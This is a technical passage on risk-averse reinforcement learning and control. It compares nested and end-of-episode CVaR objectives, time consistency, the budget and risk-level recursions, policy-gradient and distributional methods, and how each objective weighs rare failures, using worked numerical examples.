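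Shapiro's principle is persuasive for someone who goes through a single episode, but less so for a designer who runs thousands, because nine-tenths of the other cars are on the branch that one car has missed. If the designer cares about the average loss in the worst tenth of all trips, the losses on that branch help determine which trips those are.

### Why consistent evaluations must be recursive

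Ruszczyński's 2010 theorem connects consistent evaluations with the backward recursion. Let $\rho_{s,T}(C_s,\dots,C_T)$ be the risk, judged at time $s$, of all costs from then until the end. As Coache and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that these measures are monotone, that the cost at time $s$ adds to the risk as a known sum, and that a stream of zeros has zero risk. The evaluations are then time-consistent if and only if, for all times $s<t$,

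$$\rho_{s,T}(C_s,\dots,C_T)=\rho_{s,t}\big(C_s,\dots,C_{t-1},\,\rho_{t,T}(C_t,\dots,C_T)\big).$$

The proof compares the original costs with a substitute that has the same costs before time $t$, a single cost at $t$ equal to the remaining risk of the original, and nothing afterwards. The two assumptions about known sums and zeros imply that the substitute's risk at time $t$ equals that single cost. The two streams therefore have the same costs before $t$ and are equally risky from $t$ onwards in every situation. Applying the consistency condition in both directions gives them equal risk at time $s$, which is the equation. The converse follows from monotonicity, since a lower risk at $t$ cannot produce a higher one at $s$. Making the substitution one step at a time yields the nested formula.

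Re-applied CVaR fails the equation in this tree. The CVaR of going left, measured at B, is 2. If we replace that gamble with a certain loss of 2, the CVaR at the start rises from −0.7 to 2.

The theorem specifies how one-step measures must combine, but not which ones to use. The measures need not be coherent, they can differ from step to step, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer CVaR.

### What law invariance leaves

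Nested CVaR is time-consistent but not law-invariant, as the icy pass and the rockfall pass showed. Very few measures have both properties. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that a translation-invariant dynamic risk measure that is law-invariant, time-consistent and "relevant" must be entropic with a fixed θ, or one of its limits (restated in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026). Relevance means that any possible loss has positive risk, however improbable it is. The theorem also assumes sufficiently rich randomness at every step. If the measure doesn't have to be convex, θ can also be negative, which describes a taste for risk.

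Law invariance and time consistency are very restrictive together. Under law invariance, a lottery with two draws has the same value as a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Under time consistency, we can replace the second draw with a fixed amount of equal risk, its certainty equivalent. With both conditions, we can replace any part of a lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing the value of the whole. Under the theorem's conditions, the only risk measures with this property are those that average a transformed loss $u(Z)$ and then invert the transformation. Translation invariance then requires $u$ to be linear or exponential.

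We can check this with the mountain passes. At θ = 0.01, the entropic risk after one hour on the icy pass is 15.9 if there is ice and 0 if there is none. Applying the measure again to these two values at the start gives 1.70. Applying it directly to the distribution of the complete trip also gives 1.70, and the rockfall has the same risk because its distribution is the same.

Positive homogeneity excludes every θ strictly between zero and infinity. As Shapiro and Pichler note, this leaves only two coherent measures, the mean and the worst case. Cherrat and colleagues show that, among blends of CVaRs at several levels, only the mean is time-consistent for every possible pattern of information. CVaR may still cause no conflict in a particular problem, as on the rockfall pass.

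| Objective | Depends only on the distribution | Evaluations time-consistent | Scales with the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, fixed θ | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR, re-applied to the remaining loss | yes | no | yes |
| Nested CVaR | no | yes | yes |

Giving up law invariance can make the measured risk much larger. Cherrat and colleagues consider a hedge, a series of trades meant to offset the risk of a financial contract. Suppose a trader revises it $N$ times, and each revision adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so that the total error has standard deviation $\sigma$. The CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is then about 1.75σ for any $N$. Nested CVaR is $\sqrt N$ times as large, or 17.5σ for a hundred revisions, and it grows without limit as $N$ increases. The entropic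 risk stays at $\theta\sigma^2/2$. Cherrat and colleagues chose to optimise the tail of the total because nested CVaR grows in this way.

### Optimal at the start and wasteful later

An optimal policy can be inconsistent even when all the evaluations are consistent. Shapiro and Pichler give an example for the worst-case measure. Chance determines which of two nodes is reached, and the decision-maker then picks a number between 1 and 2. The loss is that number at the first node and four times that number at the second. Picking 1 at both nodes gives a worst-case loss of 4. Picking 2 at the first node and 1 at the second gives the same worst case, so both policies are optimal at the start. But the second policy is no longer optimal if the first node is reached, because its loss there is 2 when it could be 1.

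The worst case lacks strict monotonicity, which requires that if one loss is never higher than another, and is lower with positive probability, its risk is strictly lower. The mean has this property. CVaR with α below 1 lacks it, because reducing a loss outside the tail does not change the tail average, and nested CVaR therefore lacks it too. The two nodes in the example are equally likely, so nested CVaR at any α up to 0.5 is, like the worst case, unaffected by avoidable loss at the lower-loss node.

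When α is small, the value at the start may not depend at all on how the system behaves when things go well. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it minimises at every node, including those that do not affect the value at the start. Shapiro and Pichler prove that any policy obtained this way from a recursive, monotone family is time-consistent. Mixing some of the mean into each one-step CVaR is another solution, because it makes the measure strictly monotone. A learning algorithm that adjusts the policy only to lower the value at the start has neither safeguard.

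### The argument for requiring consistency

Coache and colleagues motivate dynamic measures by the conflict in the tree: behaviour planned for a future state may no longer be optimal once the agent arrives there. Written out in full, the argument for a nested training objective has four premises:

1. At some later time, something will choose the remaining actions afresh.
2. It will choose them by applying the same measure, at the same α, to the loss still ahead.
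3. If the measure is not time-consistent, those choices can depart from the plan and give a worse result on the measure used at the start.
4. Under a nested measure, the plan and the later choices agree.

The tree supports the claim that departing from the plan does harm, since the agent that changes course at B ends with a CVaR of 0 instead of −0.7. But nested CVaR does no better, because it also selects "right, then right" and ends with 0.

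Nesting helps when the agent could have avoided B. Suppose it can also take a certain gain of 0.5 (an outcome of −0.5) at the start. An agent that re-applies CVaR turns this down because it expects −0.7 from going right and then left, but at B it changes its plan and ends with 0. The nested agent takes the certain gain.

Nesting can also do much more harm than changing plans partway through an episode. Gagne and Dayan extend the original tree so that either action at B has a 10% chance of leading to a further state, which has a 10% chance of leading to another, where the agent has a 10% chance of losing 5. From the start, the probability of this loss is 1 in 10,000. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats each of these chances as certain, so the loss of 5 counts in full at the start, and the agent goes left and accepts the certain loss of 4. The table gives the CVaR of complete episodes for each agent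 in the two variants.

| Agent, at α = 0.1 | Certain gain of 0.5 available | Remote loss of 5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its original plan | −0.7 | −0.625 |
| Re-applies CVaR at B | 0 | 0.005 |
| Uses nested CVaR | −0.5 | 4 |

The agent that keeps to its plan necessarily has the best score in both columns, because its plan minimises the measure used for scoring. An advocate of nesting could reply that end-of-episode CVaR is the wrong measure, but would need a reason beyond time consistency to prefer the nested one, such as model errors that can occur separately at each step.

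### Keeping α fixed changes its meaning

The premise that later choices use the same measure at the same α is a substantial assumption, because an agent that holds α fixed becomes more cautious about episodes as a whole. At the start, α = 0.1 refers to the worst tenth of all episodes. At B, it refers to the worst tenth of the episodes that pass through B, or 1% of the total.

A precommitted policy adjusts α instead. Pflug and Pichler worked out the adjustment, which Shapiro and Pichler present for CVaR. Let $h$ be the history at the later time. Then

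$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\xi(h)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(h)}(Z\mid h)\big],\qquad 0\le\xi(h)\le\tfrac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi(h)]=1 .$$

The factor ξ is the adversary's distortion from the dual form, restricted to what the agent has observed by then. It weights each history and also sets the new level, $\alpha\xi(h)$. In the tree, the adversary gives B the largest permitted factor, 10, and the other branch a factor of 0. The level at B becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent there minimises the plain mean. Going left has a mean of −0.7, which is better than 0, so the agent keeps to its plan.

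Shapiro and Pichler's formula makes the agent less cautious after bad luck, as in the tree, because it assigns high factors to histories with high remaining risk. This contradicts their verbal description of a decision-maker who accepts more risk after encouraging results and less after discouraging ones.

Growing bolder after bad luck looks alarming in a system meant to avoid disasters. Gagne and Dayan simulated this behaviour on a grid. The agent gains 3 if it leaves the grid on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, although an agent that started there with the same α would head left. An agent that re-applies CVaR heads right at first but turns back once it has slipped down. The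 nested agent heads left from the start.

In the earlier mountain pass example, the driver on the icy road can wait for a gritting lorry at a loss of 20. With α = 0.1 for the whole trip, her level on the icy road rises to 1, so she compares an average loss of 10 with a certain loss of 20 and drives on. Many people would want her to wait. The designer can get that result without nesting by choosing α = 0.01 for the whole trip. Her level on the icy road is then 0.1, driving on has a CVaR of 100, and she waits, as planned. Her decision to drive on at α = 0.1 therefore comes partly from setting α too high for the trip.

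### What chooses again

Whether anything re-optimises partway through an episode depends on the system and the people who run it. A trained neural network with fixed weights computes its next action from its inputs without solving a new optimisation problem. If its training minimised the end-of-episode CVaR, it will go left at B even if re-optimising there would favour another action, provided that its inputs include everything the policy needs to remember. In hedging, Cherrat and colleagues note that the profit and loss accumulated so far holds the information needed to keep the commitment made at the start. Algorithms for precommitted policies include such a record in the state.

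Model predictive control, a widely used method for controlling physical systems, plans several steps ahead, applies only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. If each plan minimises the CVaR of the loss still ahead at a fixed α, the same-criterion premise holds, and the controller can behave like the agent that changes course at B. In that case, the designer has computed the risk of a plan that the controller never carries out.

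Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, use a nested objective in a model predictive controller that guards against the worst plausible value of an unknown system parameter. They found the problem intractable with one worst value for the whole planning horizon, so they allow a different worst value at each step. They call this formulation more cautious, and dynamic programming can solve it. The usual theorems cover repeated evaluation of one fixed problem, but here the horizon moves forward at every step and new measurements change the set of plausible values, so nesting does not guarantee that the controller will follow its first plan.

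Some learning algorithms re-apply the measure by design, estimating the distribution of the remaining loss in each state and choosing the action with the lowest CVaR. Cherrat and colleagues warn that improving a tail objective separately at each state optimises neither the end-of-episode objective nor, in general, any objective one could write down. Fixing the trained network's weights does not remove this inconsistency.

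Continued training on complete episodes, from the same starting conditions and with the same α, pursues the original objective. But if engineers restart training from states the system has reached in use and apply the same α to the loss from there on, B becomes a starting point, and the training will teach the system to go right. Human operators who can take over halfway through raise the same issue, since they may judge the remaining danger without regard to the original plan.

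Where choices of this kind are unavoidable, a consistent objective has an advantage because it accounts for them from the start. The designer can instead pass the adjusted α to whatever chooses next, or keep the end-of-episode measure and plan on the assumption that later choices will re-apply it. In the variant with the certain gain of 0.5, for example, an agent that foresees that it will change its plan takes the gain without needing a nested measure. Experiments are needed to measure how much inconsistency worsens results in realistic problems.

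### Measures built around a policy

A policy is time-consistent only relative to a family of conditional measures, so one can also start with the policy and look for measures that make it time-consistent. Shapiro and Pichler observed in 2016 that any problem can be made time-consistent in this way. With CVaR, it is enough to fix the reserve $w$ from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at its best value and then minimise the expected excess over it. In the tree, $w=-1$ is one such value. At B, going left exceeds $w$ by 3 with probability 0.1, so its expected excess is 0.3. Going right always exceeds $w$ by 1, so going left remains optimal. But the value of $w$ comes from solving the whole problem beforehand, including the branch the agent did not reach. Shapiro and Pichler point out that this violates Shapiro's 2009 principle.

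Shapiro and Li generalised the approach in November 2026. They start from a policy and a law-invariant measure ρ that satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but need not be convex, so value-at-risk qualifies. For every alternative policy π and every state, they assume that there is some event $E_\pi$ of positive probability in which π costs at least as much in that step as the given policy. If $\bar C$ is the given policy's cost in that step, the new one-step measure is

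$$\tilde\rho(Y)=\sup_{\pi}\ \rho\big(Y-\bar C\,\big|\,E_\pi\big),$$

which evaluates the excess over the given policy as if $E_\pi$ were certain. The given policy has no excess over itself, so its nested value is 0 in every state. Any other policy has a value of at least 0, because the supremum includes the event in which it does no better. The given policy is therefore optimal at every time, which makes it time-consistent.

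The construction can make very different policies time-consistent, each under the measures built around it. For example, policy A crashes once in a thousand car trips and then loses 1000, while policy B always loses 2, with each trip treated as a single step. Policy A loses less than B whenever A does not crash, so it meets the assumption, and measures built around A assign 0 to A and 2 to B. Policy B loses less than A whenever A crashes, so it also meets the assumption, and measures built around B assign 0 to B and 998 to A.

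Shapiro and Li's assumption compares costs one step at a time, although they describe it as the absence of a uniformly better policy. A driver who pays 5 for winter tyres before setting out spends more in that step than a driver who does not. There is no event in which the second driver's cost for that step is as high, so the assumption fails, even if the tyres prevent most of the later accidents. The construction can therefore exclude policies that accept higher costs now to improve safety later.

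Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant. The measures also count losses relative to that policy, so a loss of zero may have nonzero risk, whereas Ruszczyński's theorem assumes that it has zero risk. Pflug and Pichler's adjusted levels also depend on the chosen policy, but they reproduce the CVaR that the designer chose at the start, and they support a plan only if it was already optimal under that CVaR. Shapiro and Li's construction has no such link to an earlier criterion. A policy's time consistency is therefore not a reason to choose it until someone has justified the conditional measures without referring to the policy.

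## Optimising the tail of the whole episode

A designer who keeps the end-of-episode objective cannot rely on ordinary backward recursion to find the best policy, because the best action can depend on earlier losses that the current state does not record.

Suppose a car loses 10 in the first hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. It then reaches a junction and takes either a toll road, which costs 2, or a free narrow road, where it loses 10 with probability 0.1. The junction is the same place whatever happened before, so a policy that looks only at the current state has to choose the same road in both cases. At α = 0.2, the four possible policies compare as follows:

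| Road after no loss | Road after a loss of 10 | Episode loss (probability) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | Toll | 2 (0.9), 12 (0.1) | 7 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 0 (0.81), 10 (0.18), 20 (0.01) | 10 |
| Toll | Narrow | 2 (0.9), 10 (0.09), 20 (0.01) | 6.5 |
| Narrow | Toll | 0 (0.81), 10 (0.09), 12 (0.1) | 10.5 |

The best policy pays the toll if the car lost nothing in the first hour and takes the narrow road if it lost 10. A car that has already lost 10 is in the worst fifth of episodes whichever road it takes, so only its average remaining loss matters, and that average is lower on the narrow road. A car that has lost nothing can still avoid a loss of 10 by paying the toll.

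The same thing happens in hedging. Cherrat and colleagues point out that two price paths can leave a trader with the same holdings at the same market prices, even though the trader paid more for them on one path. Optimising end-of-episode CVaR requires a record of that difference. Optimising the entropic measure does not, because it uses an exponential, so past losses multiply every action's score by the same factor and cannot change which action is best.

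*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* studies a related problem, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. It proves that, under its conditions, a law-invariant measure permits an ordinary recursion only if the measure is the mean, the worst case or the best case. The alternatives it names are nesting, adding information to the state, and following the gradient of the objective directly. The last two are both used for end-of-episode CVaR.

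### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula. The formula minimises over $w$ and the designer minimises over policies π, so the order of the two does not matter:

$$\min_{\pi}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac1\alpha\,\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

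The inner problem is an ordinary one about an average, once the state includes the right information. The method has four steps:

1. Fix a threshold $w$ and give the system a budget $b=w$.
2. Subtract each loss from the budget, and treat the pair $(x,b)$ as the state.
3. Charge nothing during the episode. At the end, charge the amount by which the budget is overdrawn, and find the policy that minimises the average charge.
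4. Repeat for other thresholds, and keep the one with the lowest value of $w$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average charge.

Without discounting, the recursion for the third step is

$$V_t(x,b)=\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x',\,b-C_t)\big],\qquad V_T(x,b)=\max(-b,0).$$

With a discount factor, the budget also has to be divided by γ after every step, and the value multiplied by it.

In the junction example with $w=2$, the budget is still 2 after a good first hour. The toll uses it up, so the charge is 0. The narrow road overdraws it by 8 with probability 0.1, so the average charge is 0.8. The car therefore pays the toll. After a bad first hour, the budget is −8. The toll raises the overdraft to 10, while the narrow road leaves it at 8 or, with probability 0.1, raises it to 18, for an average of 9. The car therefore takes the narrow road. The average charge from the start is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and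 the score is 2 + 0.9/0.2 = 6.5.

| Threshold | Road after no loss | Road after a loss of 10 | Average charge | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Narrow | Narrow | 2.00 | 10 |
| 1 | Narrow | Narrow | 1.81 | 10.05 |
| 2 | Toll | Narrow | 0.90 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Toll | Narrow | 0.60 | 8 |
| 10 | Either | Narrow | 0.10 | 10.5 |

For a fixed policy, the score is convex in the threshold. When the policy is optimised for each threshold, the resulting score may not be convex, and here it has a second, worse local minimum at 0. A search that starts at 0 and moves in small steps will stay there, so the search has to cover the whole range of plausible thresholds.

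The result is a precommitted policy. In use, the system only has to start with the chosen budget and keep subtracting from it. However, the budget is a continuous number with no natural bounds. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) reports that many researchers have considered such methods computationally inefficient in practice for this reason.

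### Tracking a risk level instead

Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to add a different number to the state. They built on Pflug and Pichler's result that a policy can keep to its original CVaR if its level changes with what it observes. The state becomes $(x,y)$, where $y$ is the current level and starts at α, and the recursion is

$$V(x,y)=\min_a\Big\{C(x,a)+\gamma\max_{\xi}\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\xi(x')\,V\big(x',\,y\,\xi(x')\big)\Big\}.$$

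The adversary's factors ξ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average to 1. The level, unlike a budget, always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels works for every problem. One table also seemed to give the best policy for every α. Several later algorithms used the recursion, including a motion planner for automated vehicles.

Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion can give the wrong answer however fine the grid. In their counterexample, restated here as losses, α = 0.5 and a fair coin flip puts the system in state 1 or state 2. State 2 yields a gain of 10, while state 1 offers a choice between a safe action, with a loss of 0, and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. The safe action has an end-of-episode CVaR of 0, because the worst half of episodes are those that pass through state 1. The gamble has a CVaR of (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5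 = 14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion returns −4, a gain.

The adversary can give state 1 any probability between 0 and 1, and in this example that probability is also the new level there. The expected losses under its choices are:

| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Gamble | Play safe | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
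| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Highest over all probabilities | 14 | 0 | −4 |

The CVaR of each policy is the highest value in its column, and the designer wants the lower of these two maxima, which is 0. The recursion first takes the lower value in each row and then the higher of those, which is −4. This order treats the system as if it could see which distortion the adversary had chosen before choosing its action, but a real policy has to fix its action in state 1 without that knowledge. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the two orders give the same result.

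When the policy is fixed, there is no minimum to misplace, and Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion then gives the correct CVaR. They suspect this is why the error went unnoticed for years. They also note that the error does not affect methods that track a budget, because both operations in those methods are minimisations.

The error can lead to a bad policy as well as a wrong value. In a second example with three actions, the recursion computes a gain of 100 at α = 0.5 and selects an action whose CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues show that such errors can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1, and that the resulting loss in CVaR can be arbitrarily large.

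*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies that depend on the tracked level. In the three-action example, the recursion returns a policy that takes action 1 in the first state when the level is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. If the system starts at α = 0.5, it reaches this state at level 0.5 and takes action 2. The worst half of its episodes are then exactly those that pass through this state. A correct evaluation has to double their weight, which raises the level there to 1, but at level 1 the policy would take action 1. The recursion cannot double the weight and keep the action that the system actually takes, so it leaves the weights unchanged and underestimates the risk.

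Godbout and Durand prove that the computed risk of such a policy never exceeds its true CVaR. Underestimation is dangerous in a safety objective because minimising the computed risk favours policies whose risk it understates. A designer who uses the method anyway can detect the problem by simulating the chosen policy and measuring the CVaR of its complete episodes.

A single policy that chooses actions from the state and level also cannot be right for every α. In the same example, the best actions at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 2, 3 and 1 respectively, but the correct level in the first state is 0.5 in all three cases. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each α of interest, and describe the budget method as limited in the same way. But Bäuerle and Ott's inner recursion does not involve α, so once the average charge is known for every threshold, a new α only requires another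 search over thresholds. The junction table, for example, also gives an optimum of 3.8 at α = 0.5, with threshold 2, and an optimum of 2 at α = 1, with threshold 0.

### Learning from sampled episodes

Both recursions need transition probabilities and a table of states. When the policy is a neural network with parameters φ, one can instead estimate how the CVaR changes with φ and adjust φ to reduce it. This is a policy gradient method. In the reserve formula, the best $w$ is the value-at-risk. A small change in $w$ has no first-order effect at its minimum, so when that minimum is unique one can hold $w$ fixed and differentiate only the average:

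$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(Z-w)^+\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid x_t)\Big].$$

To estimate it, the algorithm runs $N$ episodes, sorts them by loss and sets $w$ to the loss that marks off the worst αN. It then makes the actions in each of those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the episode's loss exceeds $w$. The network should receive the accumulated loss as an input, because without it the best any network can achieve at the junction is 7 instead of 6.5.

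Every episode below the threshold has zero weight. With 1000 episodes and α = 0.01, only about 10 affect the update, and it takes 100,000 episodes to get 1000 useful ones. Cherrat and colleagues measure this inefficiency by the mean squared weight on an episode, which is 1 for the mean and $1/\alpha$ for CVaR. The problem is worse for failures rarer than α. A failure with a probability of 0.0001 will be missing from about nine in ten batches of 1000 episodes, and the updates from those batches carry no information about it.

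*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes another problem, "blindness to success", which collecting more episodes does not fix. Suppose a policy usually takes a route that always loses 10, but in 5% of episodes tries a new one that always loses 2. The worst 1% of episodes all lose 10, so the threshold is 10. No loss exceeds it, so the estimated gradient is zero. In a batch of 1000, the 50 successes lie outside the tail and have no effect. The CVaR itself stays at 10 until the policy takes the new route in more than 99% of episodes, so the gradient would be zero even with an infinite batch.

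Their algorithm addresses the two problems separately. To overcome the blindness, the optimiser starts with a level of 1, at which every episode counts, and gradually lowers it to α. In the route example, the early updates are the same as in ordinary training on the mean, so they favour the new route. In Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, this schedule was enough to get past the plateau.

Early in training, a schedule like this could teach the policy to take risks, because a high level gives severe losses little extra weight. The other half of the algorithm counteracts this by changing the training episodes with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for simulating rare events. The method repeatedly adjusts the distribution of starting conditions to resemble the conditions of the worst episodes. If this raised the share of tail episodes from 1% to 20%, a batch of 1000 would contain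 200 of them instead of 10. The update must then weight the episodes to correct for the oversampling.

The remedy requires a simulator that lets the designer control the conditions that make an episode dangerous, such as weather or traffic. It cannot oversample a cause of failure that the simulator lacks. It also has to find some severe episodes before it can sample them more often, which is difficult if they depend on a rare combination of events during the episode rather than on how it started.

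Cherrat and colleagues proposed another improvement in 2026, replacing the tail objective with an average. This average has the same value and gradient as the tail objective at the current policy, and is never more favourable than the tail objective for any other policy. For CVaR, it comes from holding $w$ at the current policy's value-at-risk. The algorithm improves the policy on this average with any risk-neutral method, recomputes $w$ and repeats. Each round never raises the CVaR. On hedging problems small enough for dynamic programming, their policy search came within 2% of the reference solutions.

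That result does not rule out poor local optima elsewhere. At the junction with α = 0.2, a policy that always takes the narrow road has a value-at-risk of 0. That policy is also the best response when $w$ is held at 0, so the procedure stops at a CVaR of 10 instead of reaching 6.5. A gradient method starting there faces the same barrier, but the barrier is low. As the policy begins to pay the toll after good first hours, its CVaR rises to about 10.06 before it falls.

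### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average remaining loss for each state and action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of that loss, often as a list of quantiles. It relies on the fact that, for a given policy, the remaining loss has the same distribution as the next loss plus the remaining loss from the next state. Every episode, including those outside the tail, helps fit the distribution, and one can then estimate a CVaR from the quantiles.

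The common shortcut is to re-apply CVaR, at a fixed α, to the remaining loss in every state. With α = 0.2, the toll road has a CVaR of 2 at the junction and the narrow road has a CVaR of 5, so the car always pays the toll and its end-of-episode CVaR is 7. The algorithm misses the optimum of 6.5 because it ignores what the car has already lost when it compares the roads.

The shortcut gives the same last decision as nested CVaR but can give different earlier ones. Cherrat and colleagues credit Lim and Malik, and Ávila Pires and colleagues, with showing that applying a preference date by date does not optimise the end-of-episode objective. In general, it optimises no other objective.

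To optimise end-of-episode CVaR, the algorithm has to track the budget and choose the action with the lowest expected overdraft, which it can also calculate from the learned distribution. At the junction, this rule selects the toll road if the budget is 2 and the narrow road if it is −8.

Cherrat and colleagues use the approach mainly to avoid retraining when a trading desk changes its risk preference. They learn the distribution of a hedge's profit and loss without assuming a risk preference, then apply one by weighting the quantiles. In their experiments, a single learned distribution could support planning under preferences chosen later. But the distribution describes the policy that generated it, so a new preference still requires further planning or policy improvement.

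Quantile errors also matter more when α is small. CVaR weights each quantile by at most $1/\alpha$, so at α = 0.01 an average error of 0.1 across all quantiles can change the score by as much as 10. The errors are likely to be largest in the extreme quantiles, where data are scarcest and the weight is highest. Learning the distribution makes fuller use of ordinary episodes, but it provides no evidence about failures that never occurred in training.

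### Gambling inside the tail and indifference outside it

Even an exact optimiser can return a policy that the designer dislikes, because once the budget is negative, the policy minimises the plain average of the remaining loss. If the narrow road at the junction had a 1-in-1000 risk of losing 1500 instead of its risk of losing 10, its average loss would be 1.5, still below the toll of 2. At α = 0.2, the best policy would then take this road after a bad first hour. Its CVaR would be 6.75, compared with 7 for always paying the toll, but its worst possible loss would be 1510 instead of 12.

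This follows from averaging within the tail, and someone who wants the lowest average over the worst fifth of trips should accept it. But a designer who chose CVaR to prevent catastrophes probably did not want a car to risk disaster because the trip has already gone badly. As with the driver on the icy road, a smaller α makes this behaviour less common. A separate limit on the probability of the largest losses would rule it out more directly.

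The opposite problem arises when the budget is ample. With the original narrow road and α = 0.1, always taking the narrow road has a CVaR of 11, the lowest possible, and so does taking it only after a bad first hour. Under both policies, the worst tenth of episodes consists of a loss of 20 with probability 0.01 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.09. The policies' losses differ only outside this tail, where they don't affect the objective, so an algorithm may return either policy.

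Rigter shows that several policies can attain the optimal CVaR, and gives an algorithm that finds the one with the lowest expected loss. Here that policy would always take the narrow road, which lowers the mean loss from 2.9 to 2 but raises the probability of losing 10 or more from 0.10 to 0.19. The mean is a sensible tie-breaker if the designer is content with how the tail measure treats severe losses. If not, it would be safer to break ties with a second tail measure that has a larger α. At α = 0.2, the policy that pays the toll after a good first hour scores clearly better.

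### Systems with no final step

A server or a power grid may run indefinitely, in which case there are no complete episodes to sort by loss. Discounting keeps the total loss finite, and the budget method still applies, but late failures then contribute almost nothing to the objective. With γ = 0.99, a loss after 1000 steps is weighted by about 1/23,000.

Rojas and Lee propose two requirements for a learner that never stops. It must be able to compute its risk assessments from finite memory, and new observations must keep influencing those assessments and the learner's behaviour indefinitely. A tail measure of the total loss cannot meet both requirements, because computing it over an unlimited future needs unlimited memory, and if the total stops at a fixed time, nothing that happens afterwards affects it.

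They argue that nested measures fail as well, because time consistency prevents later observations from changing how risky one prospect is relative to another. This argument is less convincing, because time consistency allows the ranking to differ from one later situation to the next. For instance, a nested value for the icy pass changes as soon as the car observes ice. The objection is stronger when the environment changes in ways the model did not include, since the one-step measures and probabilities fixed at the start may then be wrong.

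Rojas and Lee instead propose a class they call ergodic risk measures, designed to meet both requirements. Their case study focuses on CVaR in the average-reward setting, where policies are judged by their long-run performance per step. There, one can apply CVaR to the long-run distribution of single-step losses, which a learner can keep estimating from recent data. The worst 1% of steps then replaces the worst 1% of episodes.

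The CVaR of the long-run distribution of single-step losses is a different objective from the CVaR of the episode's total loss, because it ignores whether losses cluster. Suppose a system loses 50 in 1% of its steps. The single-step distribution, and therefore its CVaR, is the same whether those steps are spread out evenly or arrive in runs of ten. If the system can absorb one loss of 50 but not ten in succession, the designer has to add the accumulated damage to the state and penalise it there.

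## How each objective weighs different kinds of rare failure

At the same α, nested CVaR can score a rare failure thousands of times higher than end-of-episode CVaR does, or more than a third lower. The difference depends mainly on whether the failure comes from several unlikely events in succession, a single event that could happen at any step, or a slow build-up of small errors.

Suppose a policy either loses an amount $L$ during an episode or loses nothing. Both measures then have simple formulas, which follow from their definitions by direct calculation. The nested formulas rest on a fact about a single step. If the step leads to a high remaining risk $v$ with probability $p$, and otherwise to a lower one $u$, its CVaR is

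$$q\,v+(1-q)\,u,\qquad q=\min\Big(1,\frac p\alpha\Big).$$

In the dual form, $q$ is the probability the adversary assigns to the bad branch. At α = 0.01, $q$ is 100 times the true probability, capped at 1.

### Several unlikely events in succession

In a multi-step failure, the loss occurs only if $k$ events happen one after another. Let $p_i$ be the probability of event $i$ given that the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability of the loss is the product of the $p_i$, so the end-of-episode CVaR is

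$$L\,\min\Big(1,\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_k}{\alpha}\Big).$$

To get the nested value, we work backwards. Just before the last event, the remaining risk is $L\min(1,p_k/\alpha)$. One step earlier, the bad branch leads to that value and the other branch leads to 0, so the value shrinks by a further factor of $\min(1,p_{k-1}/\alpha)$. Continuing to the start gives

$$L\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}\min\Big(1,\frac{p_i}{\alpha}\Big).$$

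The end-of-episode formula divides by α once, while the nested formula divides by α at every event. The table applies both formulas, with α = 0.01, to five failures that each have an overall probability of one in a million.

| Probabilities of the events | End-of-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 L | 0.0001 L |
| 0.001, 0.001 | 0.0001 L | 0.01 L |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.0001 | 0.0001 L | 0.01 L |
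| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0001 L | L |
| 0.1, six times | 0.0001 L | L |

An adversary with one budget for the whole episode can make a one-in-a-million failure 100 times more likely, which raises its probability to one in ten thousand. If the budget renews at each step and the failure requires three events at different steps, the adversary can apply the factor of 100 to each event. Together these make the failure a million times more likely, which is just enough to make it certain.

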